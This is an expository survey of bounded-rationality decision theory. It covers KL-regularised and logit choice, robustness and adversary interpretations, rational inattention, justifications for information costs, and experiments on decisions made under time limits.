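Strzalecki applies the result to Daniel Ellsberg's two urns. One urn holds 50 red and 50 black balls, and the other 100 balls in an unknown mixture. Most people are indifferent between betting on red and black in either urn, but would rather bet on the known urn. Expected utility rules this out, since indifference between the colours implies that they consider red equally likely in both urns. An agent with multiplier preferences and θ = 1 values a bet with utilities 0 and 1 at 0.5 on the known urn and at 0.38 on the unknown one. An experimenter can therefore measure θ from the sure payments that people accept in place of each bet.

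The measurement requires the known urn. If every available bet is on events with unknown odds, the agent ranks the bets exactly as an expected-utility maximiser with utility −exp(−θu) would, so an observer cannot tell distrust of the model from ordinary risk aversion.

Later work relaxes the theory's assumptions of a single starting model and a fixed θ. *Making Decisions under Model Misspecification* (Cerreia-Vioglio, Hansen and colleagues, 2020) lets the agent start from several models. With a KL penalty, the agent computes an act's cautious value under each model and evaluates the act by the lowest. A fixed θ implies that the agent never learns to trust a model that keeps predicting well. In *Dynamic Concern for Misspecification* (Lanzani, 2025), the distrust fades when a model explains past observations. The agent can end up maximising expected utility, judging acts by their worst case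 or behaving as in robust control, depending on how quickly unexplained evidence raises its distrust.

### An adversary who changes the payoffs

So far the adversary has distorted the probabilities of chance events. Pedro Ortega and Daniel Lee found a different adversary inside the free-energy objective itself, where β is positive and the agent seems to be merely saving effort. Applying the second direction of the Donsker-Varadhan formula to the KL penalty gives

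F(p) = min over C of { Σ p(a) (U(a) − C(a)) + (1/β) log Σ p₀(a) exp(βC(a)) }

The agent commits to a policy p, and the adversary then subtracts an amount C(a) from the utility of each action. The last term is the adversary's penalty for doing so. Ortega and Lee derive a version with a slightly different penalty, in which the amounts subtracted differ from these only by a constant.

Brekelmans, Genewein and colleagues (2022), in *Your Policy Regularizer is Secretly an Adversary*, replace the payment with a rule: the average of exp(βC) under the default may not exceed 1. The adversary therefore can't make every action worse at once, and has to offset a charge on one action with a subsidy on another. The most damaging costs are

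C(a) = (1/β) log (p(a) / p₀(a))

so the adversary charges for actions that the agent takes more often than the default would. In the three-action example at β = 2, the Gibbs policy of 0.665, 0.245 and 0.090 faces a charge of 0.345 on the first action and subsidies of 0.155 and 0.655 on the other two. Each action is then worth 0.6545, the certainty equivalent. The agent has become indifferent, as a player who mixes between actions is at a Nash equilibrium, where neither side can gain by changing strategy alone.

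If an agent always takes the first action, the adversary lowers that action's reward by ½ log 3 = 0.549. This leaves 0.451, which equals the agent's score under the free-energy objective. Brekelmans and colleagues prove more generally that a policy earns, on average, at least its free-energy score under any change of rewards that the rule permits. They extend the result to sequences of decisions. In a small grid world with a reward of 5 for reaching a pill and −1 for stepping into water, the adversary lowers the reward for moving toward the pill and raises it for moving toward the water.

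This makes randomising look prudent, but only against an opponent who responds to the policy. If an agent has misjudged the utilities by fixed amounts that don't depend on its policy, it should still take the action with the highest expected utility, and randomising gains nothing. Ortega and Lee's method also derives an adversary from convex penalties other than the KL divergence, including the quadratic risk term that investors use to build portfolios. The result is a useful guarantee about robustness, but weak evidence that an agent with a KL penalty is hedging against anything.

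The Donsker-Varadhan formula thus supports two psychological interpretations of the same objective. In one, thinking takes effort, so the agent stops before it has fully moved away from its habits. In the other, the agent distrusts its estimate of the payoffs and spreads its choices to limit the loss if that estimate is wrong. Both interpretations assign the same score to every policy, so choice probabilities alone can't show which is correct. An experimenter would have to change something that matters in only one interpretation, for instance by allowing more time, or by guaranteeing the payoffs without changing the time allowed.

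Distrust of the odds is easier to separate from limited thinking. Suppose an agent chooses between a sure utility of 0.45 and the fair bet on 0 and 1, with a 50/50 default and β = 2. If it trusts the odds, it picks the bet about 52 per cent of the time. If it discounts the bet to 0.38, it picks the sure option about 54 per cent of the time. These patterns are hard to tell apart, but more time to think should raise β, moving the agent that trusts the odds toward always betting and the one that distrusts them toward always taking the sure option.

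## Entropy-regularised choice and the logit rule

When the default policy gives every action the same probability, it cancels out of the Gibbs distribution and leaves

p(a) = exp(βU(a)) / Σ exp(βU(b))

where the sum runs over all the actions on the menu. Economists call this the multinomial logit rule, and reinforcement-learning researchers call it the softmax or Boltzmann policy. An agent that maximises expected utility plus 1/β times entropy follows the same rule, because the divergence from a uniform default is log n minus the entropy. The rule is decades older than the free-energy objective, and some of its derivations involve no cost of thinking at all. They agree about how often the agent picks each option from a given menu, but not about how much the menu is worth to it.

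### Luce's axiom and noisy utilities

The psychologist R. Duncan Luce derived the logit rule in 1959 from a condition on behaviour alone. Independence of irrelevant alternatives (IIA) requires the ratio between the probabilities of choosing x and y to be the same in every menu that contains both. If a diner picks fish twice as often as pasta when a restaurant offers only those two, she must still do so after it adds steak. We can give one dish a weight of 1 and every other dish a weight equal to its probability divided by that of the first dish. Under IIA these weights are the same in every menu, so the probability of choosing a dish is its weight divided by the sum of the weights on the menu. Writing each weight as exp(βU) gives the logit rule. Luce assumed nothing about how the diner decides, and utility in his derivation is just a name for the logarithm of a weight.

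In the random-utility derivation, which the economist Daniel McFadden developed in the 1970s, the agent always takes the option that seems best at the moment of choice. The apparent utility of option a is U(a) + ε(a), where the random noise ε(a) is independent across options and has a Gumbel distribution, meaning that it falls below x with probability exp(−exp(−βx)). Let T(a) = exp(−β(U(a) + ε(a))), so that the option that seems best has the smallest T. Then T(a) has the same distribution as the waiting time for an alarm that goes off at a constant rate of exp(βU(a)). When several such alarms run independently, the probability that a particular one goes off first is its rate divided by the sum of the rates. The agent therefore chooses a with probability exp(βU(a)) / Σ_b exp(βU(b)), which is the logit rule.

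With three or more options and independent noise from a common distribution, choices satisfy IIA only if the noise is Gumbel. Matějka and McKay, in *Rational Inattention to Discrete Choices*, object that nobody has given a clear economic or psychological reason for the noise to take this form.

The noise can also be understood as either a passing taste or a misperception. Suppose it has mean zero and the three actions again have utilities of 1, 0.5 and 0, with β = 2. If the noise is a passing taste, it counts towards the utility the agent gets, and the menu is worth (1/β) log Σ exp(βU) = 1.204 on average, more than the average of 1 for its best option. If the noise is a misperception, the agent chooses each action with the same probability as in the first case but gets only 0.788 on average.

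### Paying to avoid mistakes

Mattsson and Weibull (2000), in *Probabilistic Choice as a Result of Mistakes*, model an agent that knows what it wants but may fail to carry it out. Avoiding mistakes takes effort, and the agent subtracts the disutility of that effort from its utility. They give axioms for a particular disutility function that yields the logit rule as a special case. Costain (2015), in *Control costs & bargaining*, explains that the rule follows when relative entropy (KL divergence) measures the precision of the agent's choices. Steverson, Brandenburger and Glimcher (2016), in *Rational Imprecision*, similarly penalise the agent for the entropy it removes by reducing mistakes.

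This is the free-energy objective with a uniform default. The menu of three actions is therefore worth 0.6545, the certainty equivalent, instead of 1.204. The gap is (log 3)/β. Mattsson and Weibull point out that their approach, unlike the usual random-utility approach, adjusts the achieved utility for the number of alternatives.

Other costs of precision give other rules. Fudenberg, Iijima and Strzalecki (2015), in *Stochastic Choice and Revealed Perturbed Utility*, study agents that maximise

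Σ [p(a) U(a) − c(p(a))]

for any smooth, strictly convex cost c whose slope falls without limit as p approaches zero, which ensures that every option has some chance. The agent may be paying to implement its choice carefully, or randomising because it is unsure of its own tastes and fears the worst, much like the agents with imaginary adversaries. At the optimum, the slope c′(p(a)) equals U(a) plus a number that is the same for every option on the menu. With the entropy cost, c(p) = (1/β) p log p, subtracting this condition for y from the one for x leaves

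log (p(x) / p(y)) = β (U(x) − U(y))

so the odds don't depend on what else is on the menu. With c(p) = −log p they do. In an example from Fudenberg and colleagues, one option has utility 1 and the others 0. With a single rival, the better option has a probability of 0.618 and odds of 1.62 to 1. With ten rivals, its odds against any one of them fall to 1.10 to 1. The entropy cost at β = 1 would keep the odds at 2.72 to 1 in both menus.

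Fudenberg and colleagues also show how to recognise such an agent from its choices. If every option has a positive probability and the observer has seen all menus of two and three items, the choices fit some cost c exactly when there is a single increasing function f for which the ratio f(p(x))/f(p(y)) is the same in every menu containing both x and y. With the entropy cost, the ratio p(x)/p(y) is itself constant, which is IIA. Only the entropy cost in this class gives IIA, and this is a better argument for it than tractability. These models overlap with random utility models, but neither class contains the other. Even random utility with independent normal noise can produce choices that fit no cost c.

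### Rational inattention

In these derivations the agent knows how good its options are, at least up to noise. Under rational inattention, which the economist Christopher Sims introduced in papers of 1998 and 2003, the agent must use limited attention to find out. The payoffs depend on an unknown state v. The agent has prior beliefs about v, decides what to learn and how precisely, and then takes the action that looks best.

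The cost is 1/β times the mutual information between what the agent learns and the state, which is the average fall in the entropy of its beliefs. Matějka and McKay show that the agent never pays for two different signals that lead to the same action, since it would be buying a distinction that it doesn't use. One can therefore leave out the signals and describe the agent by its policy in each state, p(a | v). If p̄ is the average of these policies over the states, then

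mutual information = average over v of KL(p(· | v) ‖ p̄)

and the best policy is

p(a | v) = p̄(a) exp(βU(a, v)) / Σ p̄(b) exp(βU(b, v))

This is again the Gibbs distribution, but the default is now the agent's own average behaviour. Measuring the divergence from any other default q would add KL(p̄ ‖ q) to the average, so p̄ is the default that minimises the average divergence for that behaviour. In effect, the agent chooses the default with the highest average certainty equivalent.

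Suppose a traveller can take a train worth 0.5 or a bus worth 1 if it is fast and 0 if it is slow, with β = 2. If the bus is fast half the time, her best default probability of taking it is 0.5, and she takes it 73 per cent of the time when it is fast and 27 per cent when it is slow. If the chance of a fast bus rises to 0.6, her best default rises to 0.716, and she takes the bus 87 per cent of the time when it is fast and 48 per cent when it is slow. Once the chance reaches 0.731, she always takes the bus, without learning whether it is fast. *Discrete Choice and Rational Inattention* (2017) finds such defaults by taking a trial default, working out the policy, and using the policy's average as the next trial. When the chance of a fast bus is 0.6, a trial default of 0.5 moves to 0.546, then 0.582, and settles at 0.716.

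When the prior beliefs treat all actions alike, the best default is uniform and the rule reduces to the plain logit rule. Sims's 2003 version gives the agent a fixed capacity for processing information instead of a penalty for using it. The two versions differ in the same way as the ceiling and the penalty for a single decision.

Besides changing the default, rational inattention changes what the traveller does when she already knows that the bus is fast. She has nothing to learn, so she takes it every time, whatever β is, whereas under the free-energy objective with a 50/50 default she would take it only 73 per cent of the time. To apply rational inattention to a chess player, who can see the whole board, the modeller has to treat the values of the moves as unknown facts that the player must work to discover.

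### The red bus and the blue bus

In 1960, the economist Gérard Debreu pointed out an awkward consequence of IIA. Suppose a commuter is indifferent between a train and a red bus, and takes each half the time. The bus company then adds a blue bus that differs only in colour. IIA keeps the odds between the train and the red bus at 1 to 1, and the commuter doesn't care about colour, so each of the three gets a third of the trips. The share of bus trips therefore rises from a half to two-thirds, although one would expect the train to keep its half and the buses to split the rest.

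| Rule | Train | Red bus | Blue bus |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before the blue bus arrives | 1/2 | 1/2 | – |
| Logit with a uniform default | 1/3 | 1/3 | 1/3 |
| Default of 1/2, 1/4, 1/4 | 1/2 | 1/4 | 1/4 |
| Rational inattention | 1/2 | 1/2 between the two buses | |
| Nested logit (one case) | 0.41 | 0.29 | 0.29 |

A default of 1/2 for the train and 1/4 for each bus solves the problem even when the buses are better than the train. If both buses are better by 0.5 and β = 2, the train's probability is 0.269 with one bus or two, whereas a uniform default would lower it to 0.155 with two. However, the modeller has to know in advance which options are duplicates and change the default whenever the menu changes. If the train and red bus are equally good, but the blue bus becomes so unreliable that nobody would take it, keeping the same default raises the train's probability to two-thirds and the red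 bus's to one-third, when the blue bus's passengers ought to move to the red one.

Breitmoser (2016), in *Stochastic choice, systematic mistakes and preference estimation*, weakens the axioms behind logit so that the probability of choosing an option depends on its focality as well as its utility. Focality plays much the same role as a non-uniform default, and it helps explain why people favour round numbers when they divide money.

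Under rational inattention, the modeller doesn't have to correct for the duplicates, provided the agent believes beforehand that the two buses always have the same payoff. Only the sum of their default probabilities then affects the average certainty equivalent. Matějka and McKay prove that the agent chooses the train with the same probability as before in every state, and that the buses can split the remaining probability in any way.

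Their model also covers buses that are similar but not identical. Suppose the train is again worth 0.5 and each bus is fast half the time. At β = 2, the traveller takes the train half the time if both buses always run at the same speed. If their speeds are independent, she takes it only about 12 per cent of the time, although it is the best option a quarter of the time. Once the correlation falls below about −0.21, she ignores the train and concentrates on working out which bus is faster, even though both can still be slow.

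In the same model, adding an option can make an existing one more popular, which is impossible in any random-utility model. Suppose the bus is slow with probability 0.8. At β = 2, the traveller takes the train without checking whether the bus is slow. Now add a third option that is worth 5 when the bus is slow and −5 when it is fast. This gives her a reason to check, and she takes the bus when she learns that it is fast. The overall probability that she takes the bus rises from 0 to about 0.2.

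Applied researchers usually fix this with nested logit, which sorts the options into groups and uses one β within each group and a smaller one between groups. If the β between groups is half the β within them, the two buses together are chosen 59 per cent of the time. Their share falls to exactly half only in the limit where the ratio of the between-group β to the within-group β goes to zero. Gul, Natenzon and Pesendorfer (2014), in *Random Choice as Behavioral Optimization*, extend Luce's model differently, by giving the agent a stochastic preference over the attributes of options.

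### An agent that values its ability to choose

In the *Reinforcement Learning Journal*, Pitis (2026), in *Rationalizing Boltzmann Rationality*, derives both the logit rule and a value for the menu from axioms. The difficulty is that expected-utility theory values a random choice at the average of its outcomes, 0.788 in the three-action example, while an agent with an entropy bonus values it at 1.204. Pitis's solution is to apply the expected-utility axioms only to chance events outside the agent's control. At a point where the agent itself chooses, four other conditions apply:

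- The odds between two actions depend only on the difference in their values.
- The probability of an action depends only on how much value the menu would lose without it.
- Better actions have higher probabilities.
- Improving an action never lowers the value of the menu.

The theorem covers decision problems with finitely many states, at least three actions and discounted future rewards. It also assumes that the agent's plans are consistent over time and that the agent values future choice points by their expected value over chance events. Under these assumptions, the four conditions hold exactly when, for some positive β, the agent follows the logit rule and values the menu at (1/β) log Σ exp(βU). U includes the value of what can happen later, so this "soft" value also affects earlier decisions.

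The first half of the proof comes from Luce. The odds of a over b, multiplied by the odds of b over c, must equal the odds of a over c. If the odds depend only on utility differences, the function that gives them must therefore turn sums into products, and the only increasing functions that do so are exponentials. At β = 2, for example, a utility difference of 0.5 gives odds of 2.718, and two such differences added together give odds of 2.718 × 2.718 = 7.389. This constraint requires at least three actions, so with only two, many other rules would fit.

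The second half builds up a menu one action at a time. The final value can't depend on the order in which the actions arrive, so the loss from removing an action with probability p must be −(1/β) log(1 − p). In the example, removing the worst action, which has probability 0.090, lowers the value by 0.047. Adding up these contributions gives the soft value.

Pitis calls the choice between soft values and ordinary maximisation a design decision about whether the agent values its own ability to choose. A choice that is still open can be worth more than a lottery with the same odds, since the agent may learn something and change its mind. But the argument depends heavily on the condition linking probabilities to lost value, as Pitis acknowledges, and the axioms "do not explain why choice itself is valuable".

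They also extend the bus problem from probabilities to values. At β = 2, a menu of ten identical options worth 1 each has a soft value of 1 + (log 10)/2 = 2.15, so the agent would prefer it to a single option worth 2. The nine extra copies seem to add no flexibility. Pitis likewise warns against the logit rule when actions are near-duplicates. If a language model chooses among ten paraphrases of one answer and one different answer, all equally good, the rule gives the paraphrases 91 per cent of the probability.

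The theorem doesn't directly justify the free-energy objective, either. Pitis notes that valuing menus by the certainty equivalent under a uniform default breaks the condition on lost value. If the worst of the three actions disappears and the default becomes 50/50, the certainty equivalent rises from 0.6545 to 0.810, because the agent no longer has to avoid a bad action. Soft values suit an agent for which options are only opportunities, while the certainty equivalent also accounts for the risk of choosing a bad option by mistake. Pitis states the form that the condition on the odds would take for a general default, but doesn't prove a corresponding theorem.

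### Demand without maximisation

The exponential form of the rule also affects consumer demand. Suppose the price of tea rises and the consumer receives just enough extra income to go on buying what she bought before. If she maximises utility, she won't buy more tea. A small rise in the price of tea also changes her demand for coffee by as much as an equal rise in the price of coffee would change her demand for tea. Bhandari shows that this symmetry, which economists traditionally treat as a mark of utility maximisation, can come from the Gibbs distribution instead.

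Bhandari's consumer chooses a bundle of goods x with probability proportional to

p₀(x) exp(β(U(x) − m × cost of x))

where m, the marginal value of money, takes whatever value makes average spending equal income. If m stays fixed, a rise in the price of good j changes average demand for good i at the rate −βm Cov(xᵢ, xⱼ). A covariance is the same in either order, which gives the symmetry, and a good's covariance with itself is its variance, so a higher price never raises demand for that good. The result requires m to be positive, meaning that the consumer would spend more if she could. The default must not change with prices, and the budget holds only on average.

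In Bhandari's example, both goods cost 1 and the consumer has 3 to spend. She buys 1.25 of the first and 1.75 of the second on average. The responses to the goods' own prices are −0.357 and −0.714, and each cross-response is 0.179. Bhandari identifies these numbers with the textbook compensated responses, but those adjust income instead of holding m fixed. With c for the cost of the bundle, the adjustment gives

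−βm [Cov(xᵢ, xⱼ) − Cov(xᵢ, c) Cov(xⱼ, c) / Var(c)]

which is −0.3125 for each good's own price and 0.3125 for the other's. This expression is also symmetric and never positive for a good's own price, so the main conclusion survives.

Finding these patterns in demand is therefore weak evidence that consumers maximise. Bhandari also claims that the result holds even if preferences are intransitive, which is too strong. The proof assigns each bundle a single number U(x) that stays the same at all prices, and a ranking by these numbers is always transitive. The result does not require the consumer to pick the highest-ranked bundle she can afford.

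## What the information cost stands for, and using the objective without settling it

Several derivations of the Gibbs distribution involve no cost of thinking, so a good fit to a person's choices does not show that (1/β) KL(p ‖ p₀) measures such a cost. Those who interpret the term as a cost have defended it with axioms about search, a count of the options an agent samples, and the physics of changing a memory's state. All three arguments lead to the logarithm of a probability rather than a quantity in seconds or calories.

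### Axioms about search

Ortega and colleagues treat deliberation as a search that starts from a large set of possibilities and ends in a smaller set inside it. Suppose a random draw from the large set lands in the small one with probability p. They assume that the cost f(p) of getting there depends continuously on p and on nothing else, that less probable targets cost more, and that narrowing the search in two stages costs the same as doing it in one. The last assumption means that f(pq) = f(p) + f(q). Only logarithms turn products into sums in this way, so

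f(p) = −(1/β) log p

Narrowing 1,000 possibilities to 100 therefore costs as much as narrowing 100 to 10.

The KL divergence enters when the possibilities belong to different actions. Each action starts with a share of them equal to its default probability. Deliberation discards some possibilities from each share, and the shares of what remains are the new policy. The total cost is exactly

Σ p(a) c(a) + (1/β) KL(p ‖ p₀)

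where c(a) is the cost of the narrowing within action a's own share. Ortega and colleagues define the utility of an action as a constant minus c(a). Minimising the total cost then amounts to maximising the free-energy objective.

For the three actions with utilities of 1, 0.5 and 0, a uniform default and β = 2, the costs c(a) are 0, 0.5 and 1, which average 0.2124 under the Gibbs distribution. The KL term adds 0.1331, for a total search cost of 0.3455. The KL term is therefore less than two-fifths of the search cost, and the derivation counts the rest as lost utility. This is awkward for a theory of what agents want, because a chess player wants the winning move just as much when it is hard to find.

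*Why does every choice come with an entropy tax?* (Ortega, 2024) repeats the derivation and concludes that the KL cost is unavoidable at every scale, but this holds only if costs add up across stages. A fixed cost of starting to think breaks that assumption, because an agent that thinks in two separate sessions incurs it twice. An earlier version, *An axiomatic formalization of bounded rationality based on a utility-information equivalence* (Ortega and Braun, 2010), instead put the conditions on utility itself and required more probable events to have higher utility. An agent's most common act is then by definition the one it likes best, so the theory can't represent a bad habit.

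Gottwald and Braun (2019), in *Bounded Rational Decision-Making from Elementary Computations That Reduce Uncertainty*, keep utility and probability separate and assume less about costs. An elementary computation moves some probability from a less likely option to a more likely one, like a transfer of income from poor to rich. They define a cost of deliberation as any measure that rises with every such move. If the default distribution is not uniform, they split each action into equally likely pieces and apply the rule to the pieces. For example, three actions with default probabilities of 1/6, 1/2 and 1/3 are split into one, three and two pieces.

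KL divergence qualifies as a cost under this definition, but so do many other measures, and they can rank the same policies differently. For example, no series of elementary computations leads from the policy (0.5, 0.25, 0.25) to the policy (0.4, 0.4, 0.2), or back. With a uniform default, KL divergence assigns the first policy a higher cost, 0.059 nats against 0.044. The sum of 1/p² over the options is also a permitted cost, and it is higher for the second policy, 37.5 against 36.

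Additivity again singles out KL. Choosing a restaurant and then a dish has the same KL cost as choosing the dish from one combined menu. Under a broad family of other cost functions, the cost of the single choice is at least as high as that of the two stages together, so an agent may lower its total cost by splitting the choice. Gottwald and Braun suggest that KL may be the part of the cost that no strategy can avoid, but they leave open which cost functions contain such a part.

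Real searches often take much more work than the KL divergence measures. Finding one name among 1,024 removes 10 bits of uncertainty by any method. In an alphabetical list, ten comparisons are enough, because each one halves the list. In an unsorted list, checking names one at a time takes about 512 comparisons on average. The KL divergence is 10 bits in both cases, which matches the number of comparisons for the alphabetical list but is too low by a factor of about fifty for the unsorted one.

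For modellers, the most useful result in Gottwald and Braun's paper is that raising β in the Gibbs distribution raises every permitted cost. Modellers can therefore use β to rank levels of resources without knowing which cost is right. With the same utilities and default, a player at β = 4 has deliberated more than at β = 2, but not necessarily twice as much.

### Counting draws

Rejection sampling, in which the agent draws actions from the default and accepts each with probability exp(β(U(a) − U_max)), ties the logarithm to something countable. The average number of draws is

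exp(β(U_max − V))

where V is the certainty equivalent. In the example this is exp(2 × 0.3455), or two draws, and 0.3455 is the total search cost from the axioms. An agent that wants a 99 per cent chance of accepting something has to allow for seven draws.

The average number of draws doesn't depend on the number of options, provided that utilities are spread the same way under the default. Ortega and colleagues simulated an agent choosing among a million options, with utilities equal to the squares of evenly spaced numbers between 0 and 1. At β = 10, such an agent needs about 19 draws on average, as it would with a thousand options. An agent that must find the best option has to examine all million.

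This is an attraction of the model, but the KL divergence does not measure the number of draws. In the three-action example, raising β from 2 to 10 quadruples the divergence, from 0.266 to 1.058 nats, while the average number of draws only rises from two to three. Raising β further never pushes that average above three.

The number of draws also depends on the agent's aspiration level. If the agent replaces U_max with any higher number, the choice probabilities and the divergence stay the same, but the procedure takes more draws. An agent that wrongly believes a utility of 2 is attainable needs almost 15 draws instead of two. Draws are also a good measure of effort only if each option takes the same effort to judge. For a chess player, judging a move is most of the work, and some moves take far longer to judge than others.

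Ortega and Braun also relate β to the number of draws in their urn example, where the agent keeps the best of m balls. For a continuous range of values, the match is exact if the utility of a ball is the logarithm of the share of balls no better than it, and then β = m − 1. With other utilities, the match can fail. For example, keeping the better of two draws gives the three actions probabilities of 0.556, 0.333 and 0.111. No β produces these from utilities of 1, 0.5 and 0, because equal steps in utility require equal odds between neighbouring actions, and the odds here are 1.67 and 3. Ortega and Braun prove that the two policies become alike as β and m rise together, but this follows almost automatically, because both policies end up always taking the best action. They leave the link to an algorithm's running time and memory for future work.

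### Work and heat

The physical argument starts with a single molecule in a box at temperature T. Using a piston to squeeze the molecule into a fraction p of the volume takes −kT log p of work, where k is Boltzmann's constant. Halving the volume determines one bit, namely which half the molecule is in, and takes kT log 2 of work. This is Landauer's limit, the least energy that erasing a bit can dissipate. Ortega and Braun extend the formula to a coin, a door and a train, each with two states. The logarithm stays the same, but the factor that converts information to energy, which takes the place of 1/β, grows from the coin to the train.

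At body temperature the limit is about 3 × 10⁻²¹ joules per bit, so the 0.266 nats of the example would need about 10⁻²¹ joules. A human brain runs on roughly 20 watts, so one second of thought uses about 10²² times that much energy. Computers are also far above the limit. A graphics processor that uses 700 watts to perform 10¹⁵ arithmetic operations a second uses over 200 million times the one-bit minimum on each operation. A lower bound this far below actual energy use gives no reason to think that energy use rises and falls with the KL divergence.

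The divergence also depends only on where deliberation starts and ends. A player who studies a position for an hour and returns to her first instinct has a divergence of zero. If a friend whispers an unlikely winning move and she plays it, the divergence is large even though she has hardly thought. No choice of β fixes this problem, which affects the axioms and the sampling argument as much as the physical argument.

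### The case for an as-if model

A modeller can use the objective without any of these justifications, as long as she claims only that the resulting probabilities describe behaviour. Milton Friedman defended economic models on similar grounds in 1953, using the example of an expert billiard player who shoots as if he knew the equations of mechanics.

The first advantage is that evidence about the agent's mechanism no longer counts against the model. The only test is how well the Gibbs distribution describes the agent's choices, whether the agent searches by halving a sorted list or by reading an unsorted one from the top. The modeller can also compare a person, a company and a program on the same terms, even though their internal workings differ.

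The objective also provides a benchmark, which is the highest expected utility any mechanism can attain for a given divergence from the default. *Quantifying Motor Task Performance by Bounded Rational Decision Theory* (Schach, Gottwald and Braun, 2018) uses this benchmark to measure how efficiently people use information. It treats such models mainly as answers to biologists' "why" questions, about what a behaviour is good for, but adds that their variables may also shed some light on how the behaviour comes about, without specifying a detailed mechanism.

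Critics can reply that a model of this kind explains nothing, because it attributes the player's good choices to a high β and infers the high β from those same choices. This objection is right if the modeller only fits one set of choices, but a β estimated from one comparison can also be used to predict another, which makes the model testable. With utilities of 1, 0.5 and 0 and a uniform default, odds of 2.72 between the first and second actions imply odds of 2.72 between the second and third. If the agent's actual odds between the second and third are 1.5, the model is wrong about this agent, because no single β fits both comparisons.

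The complaint still applies to questions about thinking itself. The objective cannot predict how lack of sleep affects β, or whether a clearer display would help more than ten extra seconds. Anyone who wants to improve the player's thinking, not just predict her moves, needs a model of how she thinks.

### What choices leave open

Even for forecasting, it matters which parts of the model the choices determine. The default, the utilities and β cannot be separated using choices from a single setting. Adding (1/β) log p₀(a) to each utility has the same effect as using p₀ as the default, and β and U enter only as a product. The agents in this table differ in their defaults, utilities and β, but each takes the three actions with probabilities 0.665, 0.245 and 0.090.

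| Agent | Default | Utilities | β | Probability of the first action if all utilities double |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No habit | 1/3 each | 1, 0.5, 0 | 2 | 0.867 |
| Larger utilities, smaller β | 1/3 each | 4, 2, 0 | 0.5 | 0.867 |
| Pure habit | 0.665, 0.245, 0.090 | 0, 0, 0 | any | 0.665 |
| Fights a bad habit | 0.090, 0.245, 0.665 | 2, 1, 0 | 2 | 0.950 |
| Prefers what it avoids | 1/3 each | 0, 0.5, 1 | −2 | 0.867 |

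The last column shows how changing the incentives can separate habit from preference. Doubling the utilities doubles their contribution to the log odds and leaves the default's contribution unchanged. For the agent that fights a bad habit, the log odds of the first action over the third rise from 2 to 6. This increase of 4 equals the contribution of utility at the original stakes, so the default must have contributed −2.

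The first two agents always behave the same way because they differ only in the unit of utility. This does not matter when modelling a single agent, but a modeller who wants to say that one person has a higher β than another has to assume that a prize is worth the same to both. Adding a bonus for the first action would reveal which agent has the negative β, because that agent would then take the action less often, provided it values the bonus.

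Doubling the stakes is also a poor test if β changes with them. An agent with a ceiling on its divergence makes the same choices after the doubling, as would an agent acting purely from habit. Cutting the time they have to decide would distinguish them if less time lowers the ceiling, because the habitual agent doesn't deliberate and its choices would stay the same.

Removing an option doesn't show whether the weights of the others come from habit or from preference, because the odds between them stay the same in either case. Adding an exact duplicate can help. Suppose a commuter splits trips evenly between the train and a red bus, and still takes the train half the time after an identical blue bus is added. The train and the buses are no better or worse than before, so within this model the default must have shifted. Another way to change a habit without changing preferences is to swap the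 buttons that people press for each action.

The costs of attention are as hard to recover as the preferences. In *Revealed Preference, Rational Inattention, and Costly Information Acquisition*, Caplin and Dean show that choice data can identify these costs only within limits.

All these tests rely on assumptions about what an intervention leaves unchanged. Stuart Armstrong and Sören Mindermann showed in *Occam's Razor Is Insufficient to Infer the Preferences of Irrational Agents* (2018) that some such assumptions are inescapable. They split an agent's behaviour into a reward function, for what the agent wants, and a planner, for how it turns what it wants into actions. Any reward function is compatible with any behaviour if the planner is suitable. An observer might hope that the simplest pair is the true one, but they proved that some absurd pairs are about as simple as any pair that fits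 can be:

- a perfectly rational planner with a reward for doing exactly what the agent does;
- a planner that always does its worst, with the opposite reward;
- a planner that ignores reward and simply produces the behaviour.

A realistic account, in which the agent has genuine preferences and makes mistakes, is likely to be more complex, so favouring simpler accounts counts against it. More observations don't help, because the theorem already assumes the observer knows how the agent behaves in every situation, including every experiment with higher stakes.

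The free-energy model avoids this only by allowing very few planners, those with some default and some β. The modeller chooses that restriction rather than inferring it from the data. When an experimenter doubles a cash prize and infers the default, she assumes that people like money and that the prize doesn't change their habits. These assumptions are safe for people in a laboratory, but much less so for an agent whose tastes nobody knows.

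### Choosing against the clock

In *Human Decision-Making under Limited Time*, Ortega and Stocker (2016) varied the time limit and kept the incentives fixed. Thirty people solved visual puzzles online, each with one correct answer out of eight. They trained on four puzzles with ten seconds per trial, then were tested on the same puzzles with 1.25, 2.5 or 5 seconds, without knowing the limit in advance. One puzzle appeared more often than the others. The model had a separate utility for each answer to each puzzle, one default for all puzzles and one β for each time limit.

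The predicted choice probabilities differed from the actual ones by 0.035 bits on average, compared with 0.050 bits for a softmax rule without a default. As time ran short, people fell back on favourite answers, such as the one that was right most often. Including a default improved the fit only because the experiment varied time. At a single duration, adjusting the utilities could have had the same effect.

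Ortega and Stocker measured the fit on the same choices they used to estimate the model, which makes the fit look better than it would on new choices. The model could still have fit badly, because it has only about 44 free parameters to match 105 independent choice probabilities per person. Those probabilities come from five puzzles, including the control puzzle added for the test, with three durations and eight possible answers for each.

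Two details count against reading the parameters literally. First, people had not trained on the control puzzle, a colour-reversed version of the most common one, and its fitted utilities were comparatively flat. They presumably wanted to solve it as much as the rest, so "utility" here includes what people had learned to do as well as what they wanted. Second, β rose roughly in line with the logarithm of time. If people sampled answers at a steady rate and β counted the samples, β would have quadrupled between 1.25 and 5 seconds. Three durations are too few to settle the shape of the curve, but they don't support a simple count.

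Schach and colleagues studied the question with reaching movements instead of puzzles. Ten people each completed about 7,300 trials in which they held a robotic handle and reached for one of four overlapping targets, with 300 milliseconds for the movement itself. A limit on reaction time controlled how long they could plan. When the targets were equally likely, reaction times averaged 154 milliseconds under the tight limit and 202 under the loose one. The endpoints of the movements carried 1.42 and 1.56 bits of information, respectively, about which target had lit up. Information did not grow in proportion to time, since the first 154 milliseconds yielded more than 9 bits a second and the next 48 only about 3.

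Schach and colleagues measured efficiency by comparing each person's hit rate with the best rate possible for the same amount of information, after allowing for the unsteadiness of that person's hand. Average efficiency was above 92 per cent. No mechanism can exceed 100 per cent, so the finding is that people came so close to it. Reaching is a highly practised skill, so the same closeness in less familiar tasks would be more surprising.

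The experimenters then made one of the outer targets more likely than the others. People used less information, 1.01 bits with the tight limit and 1.09 with the loose one, but hit the target about as often as before. They became more precise at frequent targets and less precise at rare ones. These results rule out the hypotheses that people carried on as before and that they kept using the same amount of information. The data don't show whether people kept β constant or aimed for the same hit rate, since both fit.

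The experiment also shows how much depends on the modeller's choices. Schach and colleagues took the default to be each person's average behaviour. They did not measure it directly, because people with almost no time to plan tend not to respond at all, rather than respond by habit. When they described each movement more coarsely, by only the target closest to it in angle, the two time limits gave 1.91 and 1.95 bits, close to the maximum of 2, and most of the effect of time pressure disappeared.

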